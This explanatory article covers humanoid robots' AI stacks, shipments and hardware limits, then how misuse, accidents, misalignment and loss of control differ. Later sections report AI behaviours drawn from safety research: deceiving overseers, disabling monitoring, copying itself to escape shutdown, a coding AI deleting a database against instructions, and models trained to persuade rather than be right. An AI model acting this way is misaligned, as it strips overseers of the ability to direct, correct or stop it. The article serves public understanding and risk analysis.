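# Could a superintelligent robot built from humanoid systems become uncontrollable? Misuse, loss of control and what experts say about takeover

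## Humanoid robots today and the AI that runs them

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with a head, two arms and usually two legs. Engineers like this shape because stairs, door handles and kitchen shelves are built for human bodies, so a robot with the same reach can in principle use them as they are. The worry that robots might turn on their owners is as old as the word "robot". Karel Čapek took the word from a Czech term for forced labour for his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the artificial workers rebel (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026).

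Today's version of the worry adds superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. No system in use in December 2026 fits that definition. Whether many humanoids could ever amount to one superintelligent machine, and whether people could still control it, depends on both the robots' AI and their bodies, which have developed at very different speeds.

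A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, such as a browser, a computer or a robot. The same model that answers questions in a chat window becomes an agent once a developer connects it to such a tool. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the new robots in the overlap between industrial machines, which have little capacity to reason, and software agents, which have no bodies. Industrial machines are still by far the larger group. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, and most of those repeat one programmed job, such as painting car doors.

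### From a spoken request to a moving hand

Rachman, Lemon and Brady imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a humanoid to bring water for some pills. Today's humanoids contain early versions of the systems that robot would need, and the request would pass through them in roughly this order.

When someone asks a humanoid robot for a drink, its microphones pick up the voice and speech software turns it into text. The text and pictures from the robot's cameras go to a large model, which breaks the request into steps: go to the kitchen, find a clean glass, fill it, carry it back, hand it over. The model is trained much like a chatbot, so nobody has to program in the fact that glasses are usually kept in cupboards. But it may take a good fraction of a second, or several seconds, to produce an answer, which is slow for a moving body.

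A smaller and faster model then works on the current step. This is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. As Perlo and colleagues explain, such models treat control as predicting the next token. In a chatbot, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the chatbot writes by predicting one after another. A vision-language-action model also has tokens for movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, divided each component of an arm's motion (a shift to the left, say, or a turn of the wrist) into 256 possible values and gave each value a token. When the model receives an image of a glass and the words "pick up the glass", it outputs the movement tokens that best fit the demonstrations in its training data. The arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle starts again. Many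 later models produce a short, smooth batch of movements at once.

The lowest layer is a controller that doesn't use language. It converts the target positions into forces at each joint, reads the joint sensors and a gyroscope, and corrects the robot's posture hundreds of times a second, because carrying a full glass shifts the body's weight and each step tips the robot off balance until the next foot lands. Figure AI, a Californian robot maker, reported in 2025 that the larger model in its Helix system reinterpreted the scene seven to nine times a second, while the smaller one updated the movements 200 times a second. Makers divide the layers differently, and some use "vision-language-action model" for the planner and the fast model together.

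A newer component, the world model, predicts how a scene will change as the robot acts. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) describes combining world models with vision-language-action models as an emerging standard design. The combination is meant to help because vision-language-action models are weak at accounting for physical rules. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid with this weakness, which may put a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

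A toppling humanoid hits the floor in about a second, so balance control must run on the robot rather than wait for a wireless connection. The planner can tolerate more delay, so developers may put it on a distant server, where it can be much larger. In Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, released in 2025, the larger part ran in a data centre, and a small part on the robot supplied movements until the next answer arrived. Later that year the company released a version that runs entirely on the robot. The Chinese carmaker XPENG says its IRON humanoid, due to enter mass production in January 2027, also runs its AI model on board, with no remote operator (Holden, 2026, *XPENG IRON Humanoid Robot Heads to Mass Production in January*).

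The "remote operator" in that claim is a person who steers the robot from elsewhere, often with a headset and hand controllers. This is called teleoperation. Developers use it to record the demonstrations that vision-language-action models learn from, and to rescue robots that get stuck. It also makes videos of robots hard to judge, because a robot folding shirts looks much the same whether a model or an unseen person is moving its arms.

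### How many there are and what they are paid to do

Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024. Shipments have risen steeply since, but the organizations that count them disagree on how steeply. There are at least three figures for 2025: Omdia's, in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026); IDC's, in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*; and the International Federation of Robotics' first tally of humanoids, in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's figure is higher than the one in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Counterpoint's newest count runs to the end of September and puts third-quarter shipments above 16,000, according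 to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese-language report of 4 December.

| Period | Humanoids shipped or sold | Who counted | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,500 | not named | Rachman and colleagues |
| 2025 | about 7,000, industrial and professional service use only | International Federation of Robotics | Reuters |
| 2025 | about 13,000 | Omdia | TechNode |
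| 2025 | about 18,000 | IDC | Jiemian |
| January to June 2026 | about 19,100 | not named | TechNode |
| January to June 2026 | over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research | Counterpoint Research |
| January to September 2026 | over 38,000 | Counterpoint Research | IT Home |

Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. The federation excludes consumer and military humanoids, and it counts only robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people. It does not require legs, and neither does Counterpoint Research, whose market survey includes the Galbot S1, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base.

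Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ even more. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000, and Bank of America's analysts estimated 90,000. Both look high as of December. Makers shipped 38,000 in the first nine months, so they would have to ship some 44,000 in the last quarter to reach 82,000, nearly three times their third-quarter total. Reaching Counterpoint's own forecast of just over 50,000 would take only about 12,000 more, so that forecast is more likely to be right, unless the higher projections cover machines that Counterpoint leaves out. Forecasts for 2030 range from about half a million shipments, in IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), to Bank of America's 1.2 million. For comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025.

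Nearly all humanoids come from China. Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, accounted for about three quarters of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The American makers best known abroad, Tesla and Figure AI, each shipped at most a few hundred in 2025, according to Omdia data reported by Fortune (2026).

Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and "data production", which means making recordings to train AI models for humanoids. About 19% went to service and guide work, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Susanne Bieller, the robotics federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, and that the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data.

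TechNode reports that more than 70% of first-half shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses, which seems to contradict this. But commercial use arguably includes a robot that a company rents out to dance at a shop opening, and a category that broad could explain most of the gap. Counterpoint's narrower categories are the better guide to what the robots do.

The paid work that exists is mostly in customer-facing jobs. IT Home reports that service and guide jobs brought most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and a pharmacy project by Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from trial to daily operation. AgiBot's robots also load machines and do assembly work for suppliers of electronics and car parts. But Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, considers factory and warehouse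 use as a whole to be still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Carmakers were among the earliest adopters, and Bieller said they were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

### Hands, batteries, balance and errors

In November 2026, J.P. Morgan analysts named hands, actuators (the motor units that move the joints), "the brain" and production capacity as four bottlenecks for humanoid robots, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*. The bank has some reason to stress parts because it also recommends shares in component suppliers, but roboticists complain of the same problems.

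Hands may be the hardest part to get right. To lift a glass of water, a hand has to grip firmly enough to hold the glass without breaking it, and people do this largely by touch. Rachman and colleagues judge mechanical hands to be far less dexterous than human ones, and how quickly engineers can close that gap is disputed. Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work. Unitree gives a running time of about two hours for its G1, one of the most widely shipped humanoids, so an eight-hour shift would take four charges. A two-legged robot uses power even to stand still, because its motors have to hold its joints in place. It can also fall, and Rachman and colleagues note that a strong wind may knock over even a state-of-the-art humanoid.

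Reliability is another problem. Getting a robot to act as its operator intended 99% of the time would be a technical feat, but if it made 10,000 movements a day, it would still make 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could be expensive in a factory, and in a hospital they could kill someone. To make only one mistake a day, the robot would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

Errors also add up within a single task. If fetching the water takes 50 movements, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all 50 go right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The robot could still deliver the water after many slips, since a hand that closes a centimetre short of the glass can try again. However, success rates tend to be lower in real workplaces than in laboratories. Shops change their stock constantly and may run the robot day and night, which exposes faults that, according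 to IT Home, laboratory benchmarks do not catch.

### Software is ahead of the machines

Software agents don't have these handicaps. By late 2026 companies routinely let AI agents write, run and correct computer code. When an agent makes a mistake, a test often fails and the agent tries again, which takes a few seconds of computing, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo it. A company can also run another thousand copies of a software agent on servers it already rents, but each additional humanoid needs its own pair of robotic hands.

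Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were only slowly pairing the new robot models with hardware good enough to use them. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, finds that robots built on general AI models are still largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage. Liu also gives reasons to expect a delay even where the AI is good enough. Adopting a robot takes much more work than opening a chatbot in a browser, because the buyer has to find the capital, certify the machine as safe, fit it into the site, maintain it and reorganise the work around it.

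The lag may not be permanent, and it could shrink unevenly. Liu points out that once the physical obstacles are removed, a software update can bring improvements in the shared model to machines already in use. Any forecast of when robots will be part of daily life looks uncertain, given how quickly Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, has changed his. He recently said that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and a year later, perhaps ten years. He now thinks it will take five to ten.

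## What combining humanoid systems would and would not create

"Combining" humanoid robots could mean building one body from the best parts of several, putting a much stronger AI model in charge of an existing robot, or connecting many robots into a fleet that runs the same software and that its maker can reach over the same network. Most of the worry about superintelligence is about the stronger model.

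### One body made from the best parts

A robot with the legs of the best walker, the hands of the most dexterous robot and the voice of the best talker could reach more places, handle more objects and talk while it works. But a superintelligence would have to outperform people in virtually every domain, including chemistry and contract law, where better legs don't help. If the same AI model runs the old robots and the new one, it will reason equally well in all of them. Pooling the robots' skills wouldn't make the new one superintelligent either, because being able to fold shirts and load a dishwasher doesn't enable a robot to read a contract.

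The new robot might even perform worse at first. Developers train a balance controller for a particular body, and heavier hands change the weight the controller has to balance.

Making a robot bigger easily increases its power to hurt people, however clever it is. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so its motors need at least eight times the energy to keep it from falling. He advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size walking humanoid.

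An older idea gives the body a larger role. Brooks recalls that in 1948 Alan Turing thought a sure way to build an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery. The machine would then roam the countryside to learn for itself, although "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Language models have weakened this idea because they learned to answer general questions from text, without a body. A body could still supply useful data about how objects move, but the learning would take place in the model.

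### When a robot talks about ruling

A voice can make a robot seem to have a mind of its own. On 7 July 2023, nine humanoids took questions from reporters in Geneva at a summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency. Asked whether robots might make better leaders, given how often humans make errors, Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics, said that humanoids have "the potential to lead with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness", according to Tech Wire Asia's *Will AI and robots take over the world?* Sophia also suggested that humans and AI work together. DW (2023) reported that the robots also said they had no intention of overthrowing anyone.

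It isn't clear how Sophia's answer was produced. ITU News' *Working together for a better AI future*, the organiser's account, calls the questions and answers "spontaneous, unscripted". But Newsday noted that some of the robots can give preprogrammed responses, and that Sophia sometimes uses lines written by a team at Hanson Robotics. If a writer composed the line, it reflects what the writer thought an audience would like. If a language model generated it, the model was continuing a conversation in which a reporter had already brought up robot leaders, and its training text probably included many stories about robots taking charge.

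A robot's remark is evidence of a plan only if a robot with that plan would be more likely to make it than a robot without one. A robot with no plans could easily have given Sophia's answer, and one that meant to seize power would have good reason to keep quiet. The reassurances are weak evidence for the same reason and shouldn't comfort anyone much. The behavior of AI systems when they have tools and a task to complete is much better evidence.

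### A stronger AI in charge of the body

If a developer built a superintelligent model and connected it to a humanoid, the result would be a superintelligent robot, but the model would have been just as intelligent on a server. It is less clear how much physical skill a stronger model would bring. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has run several tests of this with current models.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team got a four-legged robot and one day to make it fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude. Both teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to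 the ball without the controller. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which could be done in several ways and for which some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of that wrong advice, discarded the easiest method and still hadn't connected by lunch. Neither robot fetched the ball by itself, though the Claude team's could find it, walk to it and push it around.

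With only two teams and a single day, the exact size of the gap means little. All eight people used Claude daily, so working without it probably slowed the second team more than it would have slowed people who had never used it, but the organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which narrowed the gap. The day's one dangerous moment came from a human arithmetic mistake. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

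Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch* (2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics, so general improvements to a model do seem to bring some physical ability.

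But Opus 4.7 didn't fetch the ball either. It got the robot into position behind the ball, then pushed the ball clumsily. People using the handheld controller had nudged the ball home after some practice, so the limiting factor in this task was the AI's control of the robot rather than the robot's body.

A robot dog that comes with its own walking software is also much easier to control than a bare set of joints. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies on simulated and real robots, using different ways of connecting the model to the body. In some tests the model controlled the joints directly. In others it gave simple commands, such as how fast to walk and turn, to a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that controlled the joints much like the fast layers in today's humanoids.

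The models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, and none of them got a simulated Unitree G1 up from the floor. Speed is one obstacle, since controlling the legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second and the models produce one every few seconds. But speed can't be the only obstacle, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulation to wait for each command when the models controlled the joints directly.

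The models did slightly better with a simulated robot arm on a fixed base. They succeeded between 0 and 5.5% of the time when they directed its movements themselves in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Success rose steeply when a vision-language-action model proposed each movement and the language model could accept or change it, but the pair still did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the tests, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. It was more useful on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never finish by itself, solving a significant share of them.

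Small aids made a large difference. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a pointer around the camera image to identify objects and get their distance. A test of a model on its own may therefore badly understate what it could do with a good controller and a few simple tools.

Outside the simulator, none of the models could steer a robot dog once around an office corridor, mostly because they lost track of where it was. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target and sent the robot charging at the glass. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* found a similar problem with a drone that had to find and follow a person in an office. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a baseline program, built by engineers with AI help, on four of the five parts of the task. On the real drone, it stayed closer to the person than the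 baseline did, but it couldn't find its way between rooms and flew into a wall it had identified as a doorway.

### Is the AI or the hardware holding robots back?

How much a far stronger model could do with today's robots depends on whether AI or hardware limits them now. If the limit is AI, a software update could make existing robots much more useful, but if it is hardware, even a far stronger model would have to work with hands that have limited dexterity.

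Brooks argues that hardware matters, above all for touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops and fumbles the matches and takes about four times as long.

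Brooks also thinks that humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In 2025, Tesla and Figure AI were betting that a model could learn dexterity from enough video of people's hands, as earlier models had learned to recognise speech from enough audio. But he argues that speech recognition benefited from earlier work by telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Video leaves out touch, and nobody has a comparable way to record it, store it and play it back.

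In September 2025 Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken of "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a business interest in how soon humanoids become useful. Nvidia sells computers for robots, while Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it does so if humanoids will soon take over the work.

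The main reply to Brooks is that most industrial work doesn't need a human hand. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, argues this in a series on automated industry, which he discusses with Moorhouse (2026) in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers worked by a cable. A factory can make the work easier by mounting the tool directly on the robot's arm and delivering each part in the same position. On this view, factories still need people largely because robot arms can't adjust when something is out of place, a problem that much better AI could solve.

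The match demonstration partly supports both sides. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match after tidying the box and trying several times. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, which is more than most robots can do. She was mainly slow, and slowness matters less for a robot. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) finds that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day.

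Their survey also shows that simple machines do well at jobs that suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes in working warehouses, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots in such warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. If that is true and the work is profitable, Brooks's ten-year estimate was far too long.

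Results are much worse away from such settings. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tried a set of everyday challenges that Brooks had presented as a test for humanoids. It got a robot to open a lock with a key, but its robots' success rate across the challenges averaged around 52%, and no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that were not in the training data. That seems to be more a weakness of the AI than of the hands, though better touch sensors might help.

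Brooks and Binder are partly answering different questions. Brooks doubts that humanoids can soon step into any manual job, and most of the evidence from 2026 supports him. Binder asks whether machines of any shape could run heavy industry. Crude grippers may well be enough for that if the AI is as capable as a human remote worker, but no such AI exists yet. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed only that an "industrial explosion" was possible, not that it was likely. Cost is another obstacle. According to results from Anthropic's index of US job tasks, given in a summary published alongside *Project Pilot*, robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for just 0.3%.

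### Ten thousand robots with the same fault

The robots in a fleet run copies of one model, so they all have the same abilities. If one can't design a vaccine, the others can't either. But they could divide up the work, and groups of people often achieve what no member could alone. Bostrom allowed for a "collective" superintelligence made of many lesser intellects.

Dividing work among copies of a model doesn't guarantee a better result. In Project Fetch, each member of the Claude team worked with a separate copy of the model, and the team wrote about nine times as much code as its rivals. One member had almost worked out how to track the robot's position, but the coordinates were flipped. The team switched to another member's approach, failed with it, and only then returned to fix the mistake. If enough copies could somehow add up to a superintelligence, they could do so on servers, without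 robots. The robots would mainly contribute recordings of physical work, which could help train the model they all share.

A fleet does change how things go wrong. If each of 10,000 humanoids has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a dangerous failure, such as swinging an arm at full force, the fleet averages 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 failures a day.

That average is the same whether the faults are independent, like a worn joint in one robot, or come from a single error in the shared software. If the faults are independent, one robot fails about every 100 days, and two fail on the same day about once in 55 years. The shared error has a one-in-a-million chance each day of making every robot fail at once.

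| | Independent faults | One shared software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time between incidents, on average | 100 days | about 2,700 years |
| Robots that fail in an incident | almost always 1 | 10,000 |
| Most likely record after ten years | about 37 separate failures | no failures |

The fleet with the shared fault would probably look safer, because it has a better than 99% chance of going ten years without an incident. But the other fleet would regularly produce broken robots that its maker could examine and learn from. A hospital can also cope with one robot moving violently far more easily than with all of its robots doing so at once.

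Real fleets would have both kinds of fault, and shared faults could be far more common than in this example. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A robot maker can limit the damage by sending each update to a hundred robots first and waiting. That would catch a fault that shows up quickly, but not one triggered by a later date or a certain command. The shared network lets the maker repair every robot at once, unless the fault has cut the robots off from it. It could also give an attacker a way to reach them all.

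## How misuse differs from loss of control

If every robot in a fleet starts swinging its arms at full force, the cause may be a faulty update or an attacker's command. The injuries might be identical, but only an attacker intends them. The cause also determines whether preventing a recurrence takes better testing or better security. People who ask whether robots could take over usually mean a third case, in which the software works and there is no attacker, but the AI pursues an aim that nobody gave it and nobody can make it stop.

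### What each kind of failure requires

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system or robot to cause harm. The person needs enough access to give the machine commands, and the machine must be able to carry them out. The AI doesn't need aims of its own, and an obedient robot is probably more useful to a criminal than a disobedient one.

An accident is harm that nobody intended. A worn joint, a misread camera image or an ambiguous instruction can be enough.

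Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of objectives that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, describes two ways it can arise. Developers may set a goal that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely to be right. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still find its way around, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

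It is less clear whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues also call a system misaligned if its behavior conflicts with the intentions of its users or of society. By that standard, a robot could do what its maker intends and still be misaligned.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions would have to hold:

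- **Capability.** The system can hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and block attempts to stop it.
- **Propensity.** It tends to use those abilities in ways that undermine control.
- **Opportunity.** People have deployed it somewhere with enough access and permissions. An agent that manages cloud servers has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Models have become more capable since then.

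Misuse depends on what a person intended, while loss of control depends on whether anyone can still direct or stop the machine. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control under "malfunctions", separately from "malicious use". But they accept that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, whether out of malice or because they think people shouldn't restrict AI at all. Doing this to cause harm would be misuse, and if it succeeded, it would also be loss of control.

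### Three definitions of loss of control

Part of the confusion comes from older uses of "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the car industry a vehicle turning away from its driver's intended path. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a safety engineering method that treats safety problems generally as failures of control, even when every component works as designed. In that sense, a humanoid that slips on a wet floor has lost control, even though the slip has nothing to do with a takeover.

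The definition of loss of control for AI has changed even within one series of reports. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether cases counted if people could regain control only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes such cases by requiring that recovery be "either extremely costly or impossible". The older wording still appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

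The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, defines loss of control much more broadly. It refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If the "or" means that losing any one of these abilities is enough, a model that people can shut down but can't reliably direct qualifies. Stix and colleagues read it this way and argue that such cases have already happened, as when a coding AI deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. That case wouldn't count under the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

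*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. For instance, if people swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to decide cases fairly. Control also comes in degrees, and it depends on whose control is in question and at what level. A hospital might lose control of one robot and still be fully in control of its patients' care.

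| Definition | What people lose | Must the loss be permanent? | Must the AI be superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Control of one or more general-purpose AI systems | No, but recovery must be at least extremely costly | No, but it needs advanced abilities |
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No |
| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set goals and reliably achieve them | No | No, AI far below that level can be enough |

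Chin and colleagues are right that controlling the machines does little good if people can no longer get what they need. But their definition covers both an overloaded court and an AI takeover. For the question of whether a robot could become uncontrollable, the 2026 Safety Report's definition seems the most useful, because it excludes everyday failures without requiring that recovery be impossible.

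None of the three requires superintelligence, though Stix and colleagues found other writers who tie loss of control to AI that is smarter than people. The abilities a system needs to escape control depend partly on who is trying to stop it and how well they are watching. Some computer worms, which have no intelligence, have kept spreading for years after their creators stopped directing them. Superintelligence wouldn't be sufficient either, because a superintelligent robot that reliably stopped whenever its operator told it to would still be under control.

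The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic. An agent that copied itself onto thousands of forgotten computers and only played chess there might be impossible to remove but would be little more than a nuisance.

### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, the AI system undermines the people meant to control it, for example by deceiving them or disabling their monitoring. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful control, which can happen without any resistance from the AI.

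The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper chamber, gives several reasons why people might give up control of AI. An AI's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check. People may trust automated decisions too much (automation bias). Competition may also push organisations to automate more than they can oversee. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 14 experts in fields such as AI security and intelligence work, found that when agents prove useful, their operators can become less critical in reviewing the work and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away.

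A hospital might buy humanoids to carry medicines at night. They do it well, so the hospital stops hiring porters, and after five years nobody on the night shift knows where everything is. Each robot still has a working off switch, but turning them all off at once would leave patients without their medicines. If a whole society depended on AI in this way, its people might lose their influence without any AI rebelling. This idea is known as gradual disempowerment.

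Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes "adversarial" from "accidental" loss of control because he thinks they call for different emergency plans. In accidental cases where AI systems trigger one another faster than people can react, disconnecting them ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. An adversarial AI, one that is trying to stay out of human control, will adapt to each countermeasure, so he proposes escalating from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks or even power supplies. Responders would also have to find any dormant copies before switching everything back on.

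Gruetzemacher counts overdependence as accidental too, but a circuit breaker wouldn't help the hospital, because it can't manage without the robots. It would need to prepare by keeping some porters or practising working without them. Gruetzemacher recommends this kind of preparation for all of society, with backups for food, medicines and electricity. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know people can get through it.

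### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI from doing more damage and to halt the harm it has already set in motion. If an AI releases a virus, for instance, switching off the AI doesn't stop the virus from spreading.

They divide the range into three degrees:

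- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is hard to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. That figure is the $1 billion threshold that a US government assessment used in 2011 for some national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Damage from a robot wrecking a kitchen would be far below the line, but an AI that blacked out a large region for a week could easily exceed it.

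A review of 130 works, conducted to see what researchers mean by loss of control, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios ended in human extinction. Even the lowest estimate was about 21 times the threshold for a deviation, so all 12 were more serious than that. The most detailed scenarios don't include the small failures that people can observe today.

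The scenarios are placed less precisely than the two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal at a point set by its cost. They acknowledge that economic damage may not be the best measure. For example, the chess-playing agent is a case of extreme persistence and almost no severity, but the estimate would rate it low on both. The three degrees are still useful because they give a deleted database and the end of humanity different names. "Extremely costly" in the Safety Report's definition corresponds roughly to bounded loss of control.

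### Three questions for hard cases

These definitions can be difficult to apply to a particular robot. The following test is new and comes from none of the works above, although it borrows from their definitions. It asks:

1. Did a person intend the harm?
2. Does anyone still direct the system?
3. Can people stop it at a bearable cost?

A case is misuse if a person intended the harm, whatever happens afterwards. It is loss of control if nobody directs the system and nobody can stop it without unacceptable losses, whoever started it. If somebody directs the system and nobody else can stop it, that person has power over everyone else. That is a takeover by people rather than loss of control, though it may be just as frightening.

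| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Does anyone still direct it? | Can people stop it at a bearable cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked robot | Yes | Yes, the hijacker | Usually | Misuse |
| A robot whose owner orders it to hurt someone | Yes | Yes, the owner | Usually | Misuse |
| A robot that injures someone by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Accident |
| An agent that breaks into a company unasked | No | Not during the break-in | Probably | Misalignment, but not yet loss of control |
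| An AI that a criminal releases and can't recall | Yes | No longer | No | Misuse that becomes loss of control |
| A robot secretly loyal to its maker | Yes, if the maker plans harm | Yes, the maker | One robot, yes; a fleet, perhaps not | Misuse |

The owner of a hijacked robot has lost control of it in the sense that Chin and colleagues use, which depends on whose control is meant. But the Safety Report's definition requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control, and the hijacker still controls the robot. That could change if he used a program that spread from robot to robot and locked out everyone else, and then lost the password. Nobody would then be directing the robots, even though none of them had aims of its own.

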